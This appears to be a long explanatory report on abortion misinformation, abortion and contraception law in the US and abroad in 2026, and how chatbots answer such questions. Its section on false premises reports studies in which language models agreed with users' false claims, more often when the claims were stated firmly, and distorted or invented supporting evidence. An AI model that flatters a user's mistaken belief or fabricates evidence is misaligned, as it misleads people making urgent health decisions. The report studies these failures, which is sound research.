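The opposite belief is easier to test, because researchers count the abortions. Louisiana is one of thirteen states that ban abortion at all stages of pregnancy. Yet between 770 and 900 women there obtained pills each month in 2025 from online services or from clinicians in other states, according to a survey cited by the Associated Press. In Mississippi, Ms. Magazine reports, the monthly number of abortions rose from under 350 in April 2022, when abortion was legal there, to over 600 in December 2025.

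Clinicians protected by shield laws provided nearly 15,000 abortions a month nationwide by the end of 2025, up from 9,180 in June 2024, according to the Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount Report April 2022 through December 2025* (2026). The society supports legal abortion, but opponents of abortion cite the same trend to argue that telehealth has undermined the bans. In states that ban abortion or telehealth abortion, telehealth accounted for 97% to 100% of the abortions the society counted in 2025. Such counts leave out pills bought without a clinician and may include some that women received but never took.

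KFF's *Survey* (2026) found that 53% of women of reproductive age in states with bans would not know where to go for an abortion or where to look for information, up from 43% in 2024. Nationally, the share rose from 26% to 32%, according to KFF's *Women's Health Policy* page. A chatbot could help these women, but it can also reinforce mistaken beliefs about their options. When If/When/How and two partner groups asked Gemini how to get an abortion in a state with a ban, it did not mention pills by post. The groups report only one answer and don't give its date.

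Both beliefs could also suddenly become more or less accurate. Louisiana is asking the courts to end telehealth prescribing of mifepristone for the whole country, and the FDA is reviewing the same rules. In September 2026, a Supreme Court order kept the existing rules in place while the case continued. If the rules change, some providers may switch to misoprostol alone, which also ends most early pregnancies but works less well than misoprostol taken with mifepristone. Chatbots would then have to revise their answers about which medicines people receive and how well they work, even if pills still came by post.

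### What polls show about other errors

Many people wrongly believe that emergency contraceptive pills (morning-after pills) can end an early pregnancy. BenefitsPRO's *Many women unsure about availability of medication abortion, emergency contraception* (2023) reports on a KFF poll in which nearly three-quarters of adults and two-thirds of women of childbearing age held this belief.

Emergency contraception is legal in all 50 states, but The 19th (2023) reported from the same poll that only 49% of women in states with abortion bans knew it was legal where they lived, compared with 70% of women in states where abortion is legal. A woman who thinks the pill is illegal may not ask for it during the few days when it could prevent a pregnancy.

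Some people call emergency contraception an abortion without being mistaken about the medical facts. The Guttmacher Institute's *US Research Roundup* describes interviews with 64 people, of whom 11 said that using emergency contraception was an abortion and about a third said "maybe". Many were confused about how the pills work, but for some the answer depended on a woman's reason for taking them. A chatbot can correct a mistake about how the pills work and leave the definition of abortion to the user.

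Many people are wrong about their own state's abortion law. In KFF's 2024 survey, 45% of women described it correctly, 23% got it wrong and the rest were unsure. Women did best in states with full bans (51% correct) and worst in states with limits between 15 and 22 weeks (33%), probably because a ban is easier to remember than a number of weeks. In a 2023 KFF poll, 13% of adults in states with bans wrongly thought medication abortion was legal there.

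These polls ask about safety in general, so it is harder to tell from them how many people believe that abortion causes infertility. In 2018 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found that abortion does not raise the risk of later infertility. The fear has some historical basis. Infections were common when untrained people performed abortions in secret, and an untreated infection can scar the fallopian tubes. Infection is now rare after an abortion with proper care. A woman who asks how long she should wait before fertility treatment "because I had an abortion" may need only to hear that she can probably conceive without treatment.

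Public opinion on the safety of abortion pills has shifted quickly. KFF (2025) found that the share of adults who called the pills safe when taken as directed fell from 55% in May 2023 to 42% in late 2025. In June 2026, KFF (2026) found that 44% called them safe, 15% called them unsafe and 41% were unsure. Among women aged 18 to 49, the share who said "safe" rose from 41% to 52% between late 2025 and June 2026, more than sampling error would easily explain.

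Part of this disagreement is about evidence. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, reported in 2025 that insurance claims showed serious adverse events in about 11% of medication abortions. The rate on the FDA's label is below 0.5%. Critics objected that the centre did not release its data and counted events that were not serious or that the pills had not caused. KFF calls the report flawed. The lower figure has much better support, but a user who has read the higher one will learn more from an explanation of the difference than from simply being told that the pills are safe.

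Other mistaken beliefs can injure people directly. After *Dobbs*, social media users spread claims that herbs such as pennyroyal could safely end a pregnancy at home. Pennyroyal oil can destroy the liver. *Talking Abortion (Mis)information with ChatGPT on TikTok* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which about 30% of TikTok users believed such remedies were safe and effective. When Sharevski and colleagues asked ChatGPT about these herbs, its answers advised seeing a health professional first but implied that the herbs could induce an abortion. Some people who watched videos of the answers objected that they left out toxicity and dosage, and one called this "misinformation by omission".

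### "Abortion pill reversal"

A woman who changes her mind after taking mifepristone may ask how soon she has to start "the reversal". She means a course of progesterone, which some clinicians give by injection or capsule to women who have taken mifepristone but not yet misoprostol. Mifepristone blocks progesterone, and the idea is that a large extra amount will overcome the block. Calling it a reversal assumes that the treatment works, which nobody has shown. Sharevski and colleagues cite a report that Facebook interactions with posts about a reversal pill rose from 20 on June 23, 2022, to 3,500 the next day, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe*. More than a dozen states have also passed laws requiring clinicians to tell abortion patients about reversal. Courts have blocked some of these laws, but a user may still have heard of the treatment from an official leaflet.

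George Delgado and Mary Davenport, two doctors who oppose abortion, published the first case series in 2012. They followed six women who received progesterone after mifepristone, and four of them gave birth. In 2018 Delgado and colleagues published a series of 754 women. They analysed 547 and reported that 48% of the pregnancies continued, rising to 64% with injections and 68% with high oral doses. They compared these figures with their estimate that 25% of embryos survive when a woman takes only mifepristone.

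The argument depends on that comparison because neither series had an untreated group. Mifepristone alone is not a reliable abortion method. In a 2015 review, Daniel Grossman and colleagues found studies in which 8% to 46% of pregnancies were continuing one or two weeks after mifepristone alone. Survival is also more likely later in the first trimester, and in the 2018 series the reported success rate rose from 25% at five weeks to 77% at nine. Comparing results with a single figure of 25% can't separate the effect of progesterone from that of a later pregnancy.

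Clinicians could also inflate the success rate by checking with an ultrasound that the embryo was alive before starting treatment. Suppose 100 women take mifepristone and 25 of the pregnancies would continue without treatment. If 50 have already ended by the time of the scan and the clinician treats only the other 50, half of the treated pregnancies will continue even if progesterone does nothing. The 2018 study also left out women who were lost to follow-up and women who went on to complete the abortion, which makes the true rate even harder to know.

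A randomised trial avoids these problems. Mitchell Creinin and colleagues began one in California in 2019 with women who were already planning to have a procedural abortion. Each woman took mifepristone and then either progesterone or a placebo. The researchers planned to enrol 40 women but stopped at 12, after three women, one on progesterone and two on placebo, haemorrhaged severely and went to hospital by ambulance. Two other women had dropped out because of symptoms. Of the ten who remained, four of the five on progesterone and two of the five on placebo had continuing pregnancies after two weeks.

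Twelve women are too few to show whether the treatment works. If progesterone had no effect, chance would still produce a result at least this favourable to it about one time in four. The haemorrhages don't show that progesterone is dangerous, since two of the three women who had them had not received any. They suggest that taking mifepristone without misoprostol can cause severe bleeding, although with so few women the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

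In a 2023 systematic review, Bianca Stifani and Antonella Lavelanet concluded, "based mostly on poor-quality data", that pregnancies did not appear significantly more likely to continue when women took progesterone after mifepristone than when they took mifepristone alone. ACOG does not recommend the treatment and considers the claims for it unscientific.

Proponents, including the American Association of Pro-Life Obstetricians and Gynecologists, reply that progesterone is a natural hormone that doctors have long given in early pregnancy, and that the trial's result pointed in its favour. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Christina Camilleri and Stephen Sammut in which most rats stayed pregnant if they received progesterone after mifepristone. They argue that it would be wrong to give a placebo to a woman who wants to save her pregnancy. Their biological argument is plausible, but mifepristone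 binds to the progesterone receptor more tightly than progesterone does and stays in the body for days, so extra progesterone may not displace enough of it. A chatbot should call the treatment unproven, because the evidence doesn't establish that it works or that it can't work.

### How language models respond to a false premise

The largest recent test is by Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They put about 13,000 claims to several models, phrasing each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence. For the infertility belief, the prompts would range from "Does abortion cause infertility?" to "Write a report, with citations, showing that abortion causes infertility." Another language model then judged whether each answer agreed with the claim, disagreed or took no side. Its judgements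 closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of about 400 answers.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points but led to fewer neutral answers, so the models sounded more certain when they were wrong. All of them agreed with a claim more often when the user stated it more firmly.

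These rates probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary health questions. Only about 15% of the claims were about health, while 80% came from a game in which players wrote statements based on Wikipedia to fool one another. The models date from 2025, and several were small. A model can also score better on false claims just by disagreeing more often. Turning on reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B, a small model, from 55% to 67% on false claims but lowered it from 77% to 70% on true ones. That change would make the model more likely to contradict a woman who correctly believes that clinicians post pills to her state.

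Models can differ greatly in how often they reject false premises. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) tested political questions, and a GPT model rejected 84% of the false premises, whereas a Mistral model went along with 92%. Models that score well on medical answers may still fail to correct false premises. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo's answers to real cancer patients' questions scored 4.13 on average, compared with 3.20 for social workers' answers, yet doctors noticed that the models often left a patient's false premise uncorrected.

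A model may go along with a mistaken premise for several reasons. In its training text, a question about a dose is usually followed by a dose, so the model is likely to give a number. Developers then adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that models treat a confident question as a request for confirmation. They read 240 answers in which two models had supported a false claim, along with the models' reasoning. In 43% of cases the model had selected or distorted evidence to fit the claim, and in about 12% it had made evidence up, almost always when the user demanded a piece of writing.

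Reasoning can make this worse because each step builds on the one before. In many of the failures, the model expressed doubt early on, introduced a small factual error while gathering support, and then reasoned consistently from the error to a confident conclusion. Web search can also make it worse. A search for "how to reverse the abortion pill" tends to find pages by people who believe it can be done, since sceptics are less likely to write instructions. This may partly explain why some chatbots have given out a reversal helpline.

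### Correcting the belief and answering the question

A good correction tells the user what she was trying to find out. If a woman who is six weeks pregnant asks whether to take one morning-after pill or two, the chatbot could reply, "Neither will work, because the morning-after pill only prevents pregnancy. To end a pregnancy at six weeks, people usually take two other medicines, mifepristone and misoprostol, or have a short procedure at a clinic. How you can get either depends on where you live. Which state or country are you in?"

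The reply corrects the mistake in one sentence, and the rest covers her options. It doesn't tell her that this is a common misconception, explain which politicians have encouraged it or remind her to use contraception next time. She can ask about any of that.

Often only part of the belief is wrong. If a woman asks which website will get pills to her in Louisiana by Friday, the chatbot can confirm that clinicians in other states mail pills there, but add that delivery may take up to a week and that the date matters less if she is six weeks pregnant than if she is ten. It should also mention that Louisiana bans abortion, because she may not know that someone who helps her could face legal consequences.

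A woman who took mifepristone this morning and asks for "the reversal" wants to stay pregnant, so the chatbot should address that first. She should not take the misoprostol, and she should contact a clinician today. Her pregnancy may continue without treatment, and a scan can show whether it has. Researchers have not found that mifepristone causes birth defects. Some doctors offer progesterone, but nobody has shown that it improves her chances of staying pregnant. If she soaks two large pads an hour for two hours in a row, she needs emergency care.

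## Which place's law applies, and how legality differs from access

A woman who asks a chatbot "Is abortion legal here?" may want to know what the law says, whether she could get an abortion, or whether anyone would get into trouble for it. A yes or no rarely answers all three questions. Practical access is whether a person can get care, given cost, distance, time and available providers. Legal exposure is the risk that a particular person, such as the patient, a helper or a clinician, faces an investigation, a lawsuit or a prosecution.

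Texas law bans abortion for a healthy woman in Houston who is seven weeks pregnant. She can probably get one anyway, because clinicians in other states mail pills to Texas for $150 or less. The state's abortion laws exempt her from punishment, but a friend who orders the pills for her risks a lawsuit for at least $100,000, and Texas could charge the clinician with a crime that carries up to life in prison. If she asks a chatbot whether she can get an abortion, "No, it's illegal" and "Yes, you can get pills by mail" are both true, but both omit the legal risk to a friend who helps her.

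Abortion can also be legal but hard to get. Florida has allowed abortion up to six weeks since May 2024, so a woman there who is five weeks pregnant can legally have one. But Florida forbids telehealth abortion and requires a visit to a clinician at least 24 hours before the procedure or pills. If she can't arrange two appointments within a week, she may pass the six-week limit before she can get an abortion.

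A stricter abortion limit doesn't always mean a greater risk of prosecution for the woman. Nevada allows abortion for about the first six months of pregnancy, far longer than Texas, but makes it a crime for a woman to end her own pregnancy after that.

Police may investigate or arrest patients even where a statute exempts them. In April 2022 officers in Starr County, Texas, arrested Lizelle Herrera for murder over a self-managed abortion, although the state's homicide law did not apply to a woman's conduct towards her own pregnancy. She was jailed, and the prosecutor dropped the charge within days. If/When/How counted 61 people whom US authorities investigated or arrested between 2000 and 2020 for allegedly ending their own pregnancies or helping someone else to. The number is small for two decades, but because of such cases it is safer for a chatbot to say "the law does not punish patients"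 than "you have nothing to worry about".

### Which place counts

In the US, which state's abortion law applies often depends more on where the patient is at the time of care than on where she lives. A state's criminal law mostly covers what happens inside its borders, so a Texan in a New Mexico clinic is under New Mexico's abortion law. Her home state still affects who pays, because Medicaid and many insurance plans follow state rules on abortion coverage.

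It is harder to tell which law applies to telehealth because the patient and the clinician are in different places. Medical boards ordinarily treat the patient's location as the place of care, so a doctor who sees a patient in Texas by video usually needs a Texas licence. Shield laws use the clinician's location instead, and a state with such a law will not help anyone punish care that is legal there. New York can therefore treat a prescription as legal care provided in New York, while Texas treats the same prescription as an illegal abortion in Texas.

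Other laws can apply along a parcel's route. Federal rules determine whether a pharmacy may mail mifepristone. Louisiana has classed mifepristone and misoprostol as controlled substances since October 2024. A Texan who has pills sent to a friend in Shreveport therefore exposes the friend to Louisiana's drug laws as well as its abortion ban. The Comstock Act, a federal law of 1873, forbids mailing articles meant for abortion. President Biden's Justice Department read it as covering only senders who intend an illegal abortion, according to KFF's *The Intersection of State and Federal Policies on Access to Medication Abortion* (2025). Opponents of abortion argue that the Act's wording has no such limit, so it would apply even if abortion is legal at both ends of the journey.

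### A Texan who travels

Suppose the woman in Houston goes to Albuquerque, roughly 900 miles by road. New Mexico has no gestational limit, and its clinicians can treat her as they would a local patient. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in his *Dobbs* concurrence that a state could not bar its residents from traveling to another state for an abortion, because of the constitutional right to interstate travel. No other justice joined that concurrence, so it isn't a ruling, though it strongly suggests how the Court would decide the question.

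People who help a woman travel for an abortion may have less legal protection than she does. In October 2023 Lubbock County, Texas, adopted an ordinance that lets private citizens sue anyone who drives a woman to an abortion on its rural roads, though not the woman herself. In Alabama, however, a federal judge ruled in March 2025 that the state's attorney general could not prosecute groups that help residents travel for legal abortions.

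Her choice of method matters too. A procedure would take place entirely in New Mexico, but with medication she might swallow the mifepristone at the clinic and take the misoprostol at home in Houston a day or two later, so part of the abortion would happen in Texas. Texas law exempts her, but it may not exempt her husband if he hands her the tablets. Concern about this kind of legal risk led some clinics to change what they offered. In mid-2022 Planned Parenthood of Montana stopped giving abortion pills to patients from several states with bans, though it still offered them procedures. A traveller can avoid the problem by staying until she has taken both medicines, but she would have to pay for another night or two in a hotel.

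The Guttmacher Institute estimates that 142,000 people crossed state lines for an abortion in 2025. KFF's *10 Things to Know About Abortion Access Since the Dobbs Decision* points to the extra cost of the journey and the wages lost while traveling, which make the right to travel less useful to a woman with no paid leave.

### A Texan with a clinician in New York

If the same woman stays in Houston, she can fill in a form for a clinician in New York, who reviews it, prescribes the pills and has them mailed to her. The Guttmacher Institute reports that, as of June 2026, eight states had shield laws that explicitly cover clinicians who treat patients in states with bans. Clinicians provided 91,000 telehealth abortions in states with total bans in 2025, up from 72,000 in 2024.

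One New York doctor's case shows what a shield law does. In December 2024 Texas sued her for practising there without a licence and breaking its abortion laws. She did not respond, and in February 2025 a Texas court ordered her to pay $100,000 and to stop prescribing to Texans. Texas needed a New York county clerk to file the judgment before it could collect the money, but the clerk twice refused. A Louisiana grand jury also indicted her in January 2025, and New York's governor refused to extradite her.

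The US Constitution requires a state to hand over a person who flees justice in another state. A doctor who wrote a prescription while in New York did not flee Louisiana, so New York has a legal reason to refuse to hand her over. But New York's protection binds only its own officials. If she travelled to Louisiana, police there could arrest her. A federal court might also still order New York to honour the Texas judgment.

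It also does not protect a helper in the patient's state. The Louisiana grand jury indicted the patient's mother too, for obtaining the pills for her teenage daughter. The prosecutor said the girl had wanted to keep the pregnancy. If he was right, the case supports many opponents' complaint that remote prescribing makes coercion harder to notice. A Louisiana prosecutor could also bring the same charge against a parent whose daughter does want the abortion.

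Opponents of shield laws argue that *Dobbs* left abortion to each state's voters and that New York is helping its doctors override Louisiana's choice. Supporters answer that Louisiana has no right to regulate a doctor in New York. Each side wants its own state's law to govern the whole transaction, and as of mid-2026 each state was still acting as if its law did.

### A student with two addresses

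A 19-year-old whose parents live in Chicago and who attends university in Nashville may well answer "Illinois" when a chatbot asks "Which state do you live in?" The chatbot may then tell her that abortion is legal until viability, which is correct when she is in Illinois. At university she is in Tennessee, which bans abortion, and an Illinois clinician can't treat her there as if she were still in Chicago. Illinois isn't one of the eight states that explicitly protect telehealth across state lines.

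Her options include going home, driving about three hours to one of the clinics in Carbondale, in southern Illinois, or asking a clinician in a state such as Massachusetts to post pills to Nashville. If she uses her parents' insurance, the insurer may write to them about the claim. The chatbot would do better to ask where she will be when she has the appointment and takes the pills.

A student from Nashville at a university in Chicago can get care near campus under the same law as her Illinois classmates. But if she flies home for the holidays between taking the mifepristone and the misoprostol, she finishes the abortion in Tennessee.

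Age complicates this further. Since June 2022, Illinois has not required clinicians to notify a minor's parents of an abortion, even if the patient is a 17-year-old visiting from Tennessee. Some states with bans target adults who take minors to other states for abortions. A 2023 Idaho law makes it a crime for an adult to help a minor get an abortion, even in another state, if the adult hides it from the minor's parents. In December 2024, a federal appeals court let most of the law take effect but, on free-speech grounds, blocked its ban on "recruiting" minors.

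### Texas's HB 7

A ban is difficult to enforce against a supplier whose own state won't cooperate. Texas tried to get around this with HB 7, which took effect on December 4, 2025. It lets private citizens sue anyone who makes, distributes, mails or provides abortion pills to or from Texas. The Texas Tribune's *New Texas law restricting abortion pills beefs up an existing legal tool* (2025) lists as possible defendants doctors who prescribe the pills, organisations that mail them, and relatives or friends who order them for someone else. No one can sue the pregnant woman for seeking or taking the pills.

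A losing defendant pays at least $100,000. A plaintiff who is related to the fetus can keep all of it. According to The Texas Tribune's *Bill allowing private citizens to sue over abortion pills* (2025), any other plaintiff keeps 10% and must give the rest to a charity. A stranger could make $10,000 from a successful claim, which is why critics call the measure a bounty law. Its defenders can say that it targets suppliers, not the women who take the pills.

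Private lawsuits could matter more outside Texas than another criminal law would. States must normally honour each other's civil judgments, but they don't have to collect each other's penalties. If a man sues over his girlfriend's abortion and wins, he can argue that the money compensates him for a loss. If the plaintiff is a stranger who has lost nothing, a New York court would have better grounds to call the award a penalty and refuse to collect it. Some plaintiffs sued before HB 7, including a man who filed suit in Texas in July 2025 against a California doctor for posting pills to the man's girlfriend. He relied on Texas law and the Comstock Act.

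A friend in Houston can't use any of these arguments about borders, because she and her bank account are both in Texas. If the patient orders for herself, the friend has supplied nothing, so "Who is placing the order?" is one of the more useful questions to ask before describing the risk.

### The United States in late 2026

The Guttmacher Institute's *Table 1. Laws Prohibiting or Limiting Abortion Provision Currently in Effect* gives the position as of November 2026:

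| Limit in force | Where |
|---|---|
| Ban at every stage | In the South: Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama, Tennessee, Kentucky and West Virginia. Elsewhere: Idaho, Indiana, North Dakota and South Dakota |
| 6 weeks | Florida, Georgia, Iowa, South Carolina |
| 12 weeks | Nebraska, North Carolina |
| 18 weeks | Utah |
| 20 to 24 weeks | Kansas (22); Ohio and Wisconsin (20 from fertilisation); Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania (24); New York (24, or viability); Nevada (24 from fertilisation) |
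| Viability | Arizona, California, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Maine, Missouri, Montana, Rhode Island, Washington, Wyoming |
| Third trimester | Virginia |
| No gestational limit | Alaska, Colorado, District of Columbia, Maryland, Michigan, Minnesota, New Jersey, New Mexico, Oregon, Vermont |

Some of these limits are counted from fertilisation, about two weeks later than the usual starting point, the first day of the last period. Ohio's 20 weeks is therefore about 22 by the usual count, and Nevada's 24 is about 26. Even specialists can get the starting point wrong. KFF's telehealth brief gives the limit on mifepristone's label as ten weeks after the first day of a "missed" period, but the label counts from the last period, about four weeks earlier.

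All thirteen bans have an exception to save the woman's life, but only five have one for rape, and most of those apply only early in pregnancy. West Virginia's rape exception applies until eight weeks after fertilisation for adults and fourteen for minors. Texas allows an abortion to prevent serious harm to a woman's physical health but has no exception for rape. The Guttmacher Institute warns that an exception does not ensure that any provider is available or willing to use it, so a chatbot that lists the exceptions describes the law but may say little about access.

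Treatment for a miscarriage or an ectopic pregnancy is legal in every state, although doctors have sometimes delayed it for fear of the bans. South Dakota amended its definition of abortion in 2026 to exclude care for pregnancy loss. Supporters expect such laws to reassure doctors. The Guttmacher Institute objects that the laws falsely separate this care from abortion, since both use the same medicines and procedures.

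Abortion-law trackers sometimes disagree. Wyoming's Supreme Court struck down two bans early in 2026, the legislature passed a six-week ban less than two months later, and a court had blocked that ban by mid-June. KFF's *Abortion in the United States Dashboard* still showed a six-week limit on a map dated August 10, whereas the Guttmacher Institute's table for November lists the limit as viability. Unless the ban was back in force for part of the summer, KFF's map was two months out of date and could have led a woman in Cheyenne who was eight weeks pregnant to believe, wrongly, that she was too late for a legal abortion there.

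Four states voted on abortion on November 3, 2026. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026) reports that Missouri voters rejected a ban with exceptions for medical emergencies, fetal anomalies, rape and incest, so the right to abortion until viability remains. Virginia voters added a right to reproductive freedom to the state constitution, Nevada voters approved an abortion-rights measure, and Idaho voters rejected one.

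These results change very little for a woman who wants an appointment in December. Missouri and Idaho kept their existing laws, and Virginia and Nevada already allowed abortion well into the second trimester. The votes matter more for what future legislatures can do. A reader who saw only the headline "abortion-rights wins" might think abortion had just become legal somewhere.

Limits in weeks also leave out waiting periods. Since 2023 North Carolina has required in-person counselling 72 hours before an abortion, and patients have to complete both visits before the end of the twelfth week. Utah also has a 72-hour wait. In February 2026 an Arizona court struck down the state's waiting period and its bans on telehealth abortion and mailing abortion pills, under a constitutional right voters approved in 2024. Arizona's limit stayed at viability, so anyone who checked only the limit would have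 missed the change.

Rules on parental involvement also vary by state. Florida has required both parental notice and parental consent for patients under 18 since 2020. In Massachusetts, since the end of that year, only patients under 16 have needed consent from a parent or a judge. A 16-year-old in Boston can therefore decide for herself, but a chatbot needs her age to give her that answer.

Legal risk is growing in some places even where the ban stays the same. By June 3, 2026, legislators in 21 states had introduced 58 bills to criminalise selling, buying or distributing abortion pills, and Iowa, Mississippi, Oklahoma and South Dakota had each enacted one. Mississippi's law covers buying pills as well as selling them. The Guttmacher Institute thinks such laws are aimed mainly at suppliers but might sometimes lead to patients being prosecuted. Eight states also had bills that would explicitly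 punish a woman for having an abortion, but none had passed by that date.

### Mifepristone by telehealth

Federal rules could change access in every state, including those that protect abortion. In 2021 the FDA stopped requiring patients to collect mifepristone in person, and it made the change permanent in 2023. Louisiana has sued to restore the requirement, arguing that pills sent by mail undermine its abortion ban.

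On May 1, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi, reinstated the old rule nationwide while the case continued. Michigan Public's *Despite state bans, abortions have almost doubled. The reason?* (2026) describes the effect on a Massachusetts service that ships pills to about 3,500 patients a month. Its director, Angel Foster, told patients they could have a refund, wait to see what happened, or receive misoprostol alone.

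The US Supreme Court docket in *Danco Laboratories, LLC, Applicant v. Louisiana, et al* (2026) shows that Justice Samuel Alito suspended the order on May 4. On May 14 the full Court blocked it for longer. A chatbot asked about pills by post would have needed to give a different answer on May 2 than on April 30 or May 5.

The US Supreme Court gave no reasons in *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana, et al* (2026). In his dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the Comstock Act makes it a crime to mail mifepristone for abortions, and that the manufacturers could not complain of lost profits from a "criminal enterprise". The best counterargument is the Biden administration's, that mailing the drug does not prove an intent to break the law because it has legal uses in every state, including to save a woman's life.

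According to JURIST's *Supreme Court preserves telehealth access to abortion pill mifepristone pending appeal* (2026), the Supreme Court's order lasts until the Fifth Circuit decides the appeal and any request for Supreme Court review is over. If the justices decline to hear the case, the order ends automatically. The appeal judges heard arguments on September 9 and questioned whether Louisiana had the right to sue. Even a decision in Louisiana's favour would not immediately stop the pills being sent by post.

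The FDA is reviewing the drug's safety. It said in an October 7 court filing that it expected to finish a study by mid-December 2026 and report by March 2027, after which it would decide on any new restrictions. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue* that the agency is searching reports of injuries and side effects from health networks and insurers for unknown problems. This kind of search can show that an event is more common than expected among women who took the drug, but it can't by itself show that the drug was the cause, because women with complicated pregnancies may differ from the rest in other ways.

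Both sides have criticized the review. Americans United for Life, which opposes abortion, condemned the timetable as a failure of leadership, while Common Dreams' *Court Lets US Abortion Pill Access Continue* (2026) cites critics who call the review a sham. The review has also delayed a separate lawsuit that seeks to revoke mifepristone's approval. In *Judge Pauses Case to Stop Abortion Pills Until After Election*, on the anti-abortion site LifeNews, Ertelt (2026) reports that the judge put off any ruling until at least December 1.

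Other litigation could loosen the rules. AFP's *US court rules abortion pill restrictions 'unlawful'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal court held the FDA's remaining restrictions on mifepristone unlawful and told the agency to reconsider them. But if the in-person rule returned, a woman in Seattle would have to collect her mifepristone from a clinic even though Washington's abortion law had not changed.

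### Germany, Britain, Italy and El Salvador

In Germany, abortion on request is unlawful but carries no punishment if a doctor performs it within twelve weeks of conception and the woman has had counselling first. She needs a certificate from a state-recognised counselling centre. Three full days must pass between the counselling and the abortion, so a woman counselled on a Monday can have the abortion on Friday at the earliest. The doctor who performs the abortion can't be the counsellor.

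Telling a woman in Munich that abortion is illegal is defensible as a description of German law, but it doesn't help her get an appointment. "Legal up to twelve weeks" is a friendlier answer, but she may not find out until the last week that she needs a counselling certificate. An abortion after rape, or because of a serious danger to the woman's health, is lawful and doesn't require the certificate. The number of German practices and hospitals that perform abortions roughly halved between 2003 and the early 2020s, so access to care has changed more than the law has.

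In 2026, Parliament ended the prosecution of women in England and Wales for ending their own pregnancies, but it did not change when a doctor may provide an abortion. The Abortion Act of 1967 still requires two doctors to approve an abortion and sets a general limit of 24 weeks, with exceptions. Women can still take both abortion pills at home only up to ten weeks. A woman who ends her own pregnancy at 30 weeks no longer commits an offence, but a person who knowingly supplies the pills for it does.

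The change followed cases such as Carla Foster's. A court jailed her in 2023 for taking abortion pills from a telehealth service when she was more than 30 weeks pregnant. Supporters argued that investigations were also frightening women who had miscarried. Opponents feared that without the threat of prosecution, more women would attempt late abortions at home, which are dangerous for the women and fatal to fetuses that could otherwise survive. Both effects are plausible, and it is too early to measure either. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own abortion laws, so a chatbot that gives one answer for the whole UK is wrong.

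In Italy, abortion is legal but can be hard to obtain. Since 1978 the law has allowed it on broad grounds in the first 90 days, usually after a seven-day wait. The law also lets health workers refuse to take part on grounds of conscience. In 2022 about six in ten gynaecologists refused nationally, and more than eight in ten in Sicily. A woman in Sicily has the same legal right as women elsewhere in Italy but may have to travel to use it. If the first hospital turns her away, the seven-day wait leaves her even less time before the 90-day limit.

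In El Salvador, the patient is most at risk. The country has banned abortion without exception since 1998, and a woman who has one faces two to eight years in prison. Prosecutors have also charged women with aggravated homicide, which carries up to 50 years, after what the women said were miscarriages or stillbirths. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held the state responsible in the case of Manuela, who went to hospital after losing a pregnancy. A doctor reported her to the authorities, a court sentenced her to 30 years, and she died of cancer in custody.

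The usual advice to seek emergency care for heavy bleeding is still right in San Salvador, because untreated bleeding can kill. But a woman who follows it there takes a legal risk that a woman in London does not. A chatbot that gives both women the same warning leaves out that risk.

### Contraception

Contraception is legal throughout the US, but the rules on who can get it, and from whom, vary by state. In California, minors can consent for themselves. Texas generally requires a parent's consent before a clinic can prescribe birth control to a minor. Clinics in Title X, a federal family-planning programme, were an exception until the Fifth Circuit ruled in March 2024 that the programme did not override Texas law.

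Here too, what a person can obtain depends on more than the law on prescriptions. A 16-year-old in Houston who can't get the combined pill from a clinic without her mother's consent can buy Opill, a progestogen-only pill, from a shop. The FDA approved it for sale without a prescription in 2023, with no age limit. She can also buy levonorgestrel emergency contraception this way, but ulipristal needs a prescription.

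The rules on pharmacists' refusals also vary by state. Arkansas and Mississippi let pharmacists refuse to supply contraceptives on grounds of conscience. Washington requires pharmacies to provide lawful medicines promptly, so a pharmacist who objects needs a colleague to step in. Two pharmacies in the same town may also behave differently, and emergency contraception works less well with each day a woman spends looking for another pharmacy.

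Some states are widening access to contraception. In the first half of 2026, Virginia enacted a right to contraception, and Georgia passed a bill to let pharmacists dispense contraceptives without a doctor's prescription. Georgia still has a six-week limit on abortion, so a chatbot can't infer a state's rules on contraception from its abortion law.

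## How accurately chatbots state abortion law

Graders can mark answers about abortion law with less dispute than medical answers, because a statute or court order usually settles what the law is on a given day. Tests so far have found many mistakes, and have also found that a chatbot can do badly on a state's law in one test and well in another, depending on what the researchers asked.

### A pilot in three states

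*Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?* (Encarnación and Metaxa, 2025) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Gemini 1.5 Flash on three states with very different laws. Alabama bans abortion, Pennsylvania allows it until 24 weeks with many conditions, and New Jersey has no gestational limit.

The researchers wrote six questions based on Reddit posts. Three asked whether a patient has to wait for a "D&C" (dilation and curettage), which doctors use after miscarriages and for abortions. Only one of these mentioned abortion. The other three asked about restrictions in general, and the longest also asked about exceptions and protections. Each chatbot answered each question three times for each state, for a total of 108 long answers. The researchers compared the answers with state websites and with summaries by KFF, the Guttmacher Institute and the Center for Reproductive Rights, a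 legal group that supports abortion rights.

They judged 34% of the answers incorrect and 45% incomplete. New Jersey had the most incorrect answers, although its law is the simplest of the three. One answer from ChatGPT described a mandatory 24-hour waiting period after the first consultation, which New Jersey does not have. A woman who believed it might take an unnecessary second day off work.

Incomplete answers followed a different pattern. For Pennsylvania, 25 of 36 answers were incomplete, compared with 22 for Alabama and two for New Jersey, partly because some states had more law to list. Encarnación and Metaxa expected an answer to include every relevant statute, so an answer about Pennsylvania's restrictions could be marked incomplete for leaving out the parental consent rule, even though a 30-year-old wouldn't need it.

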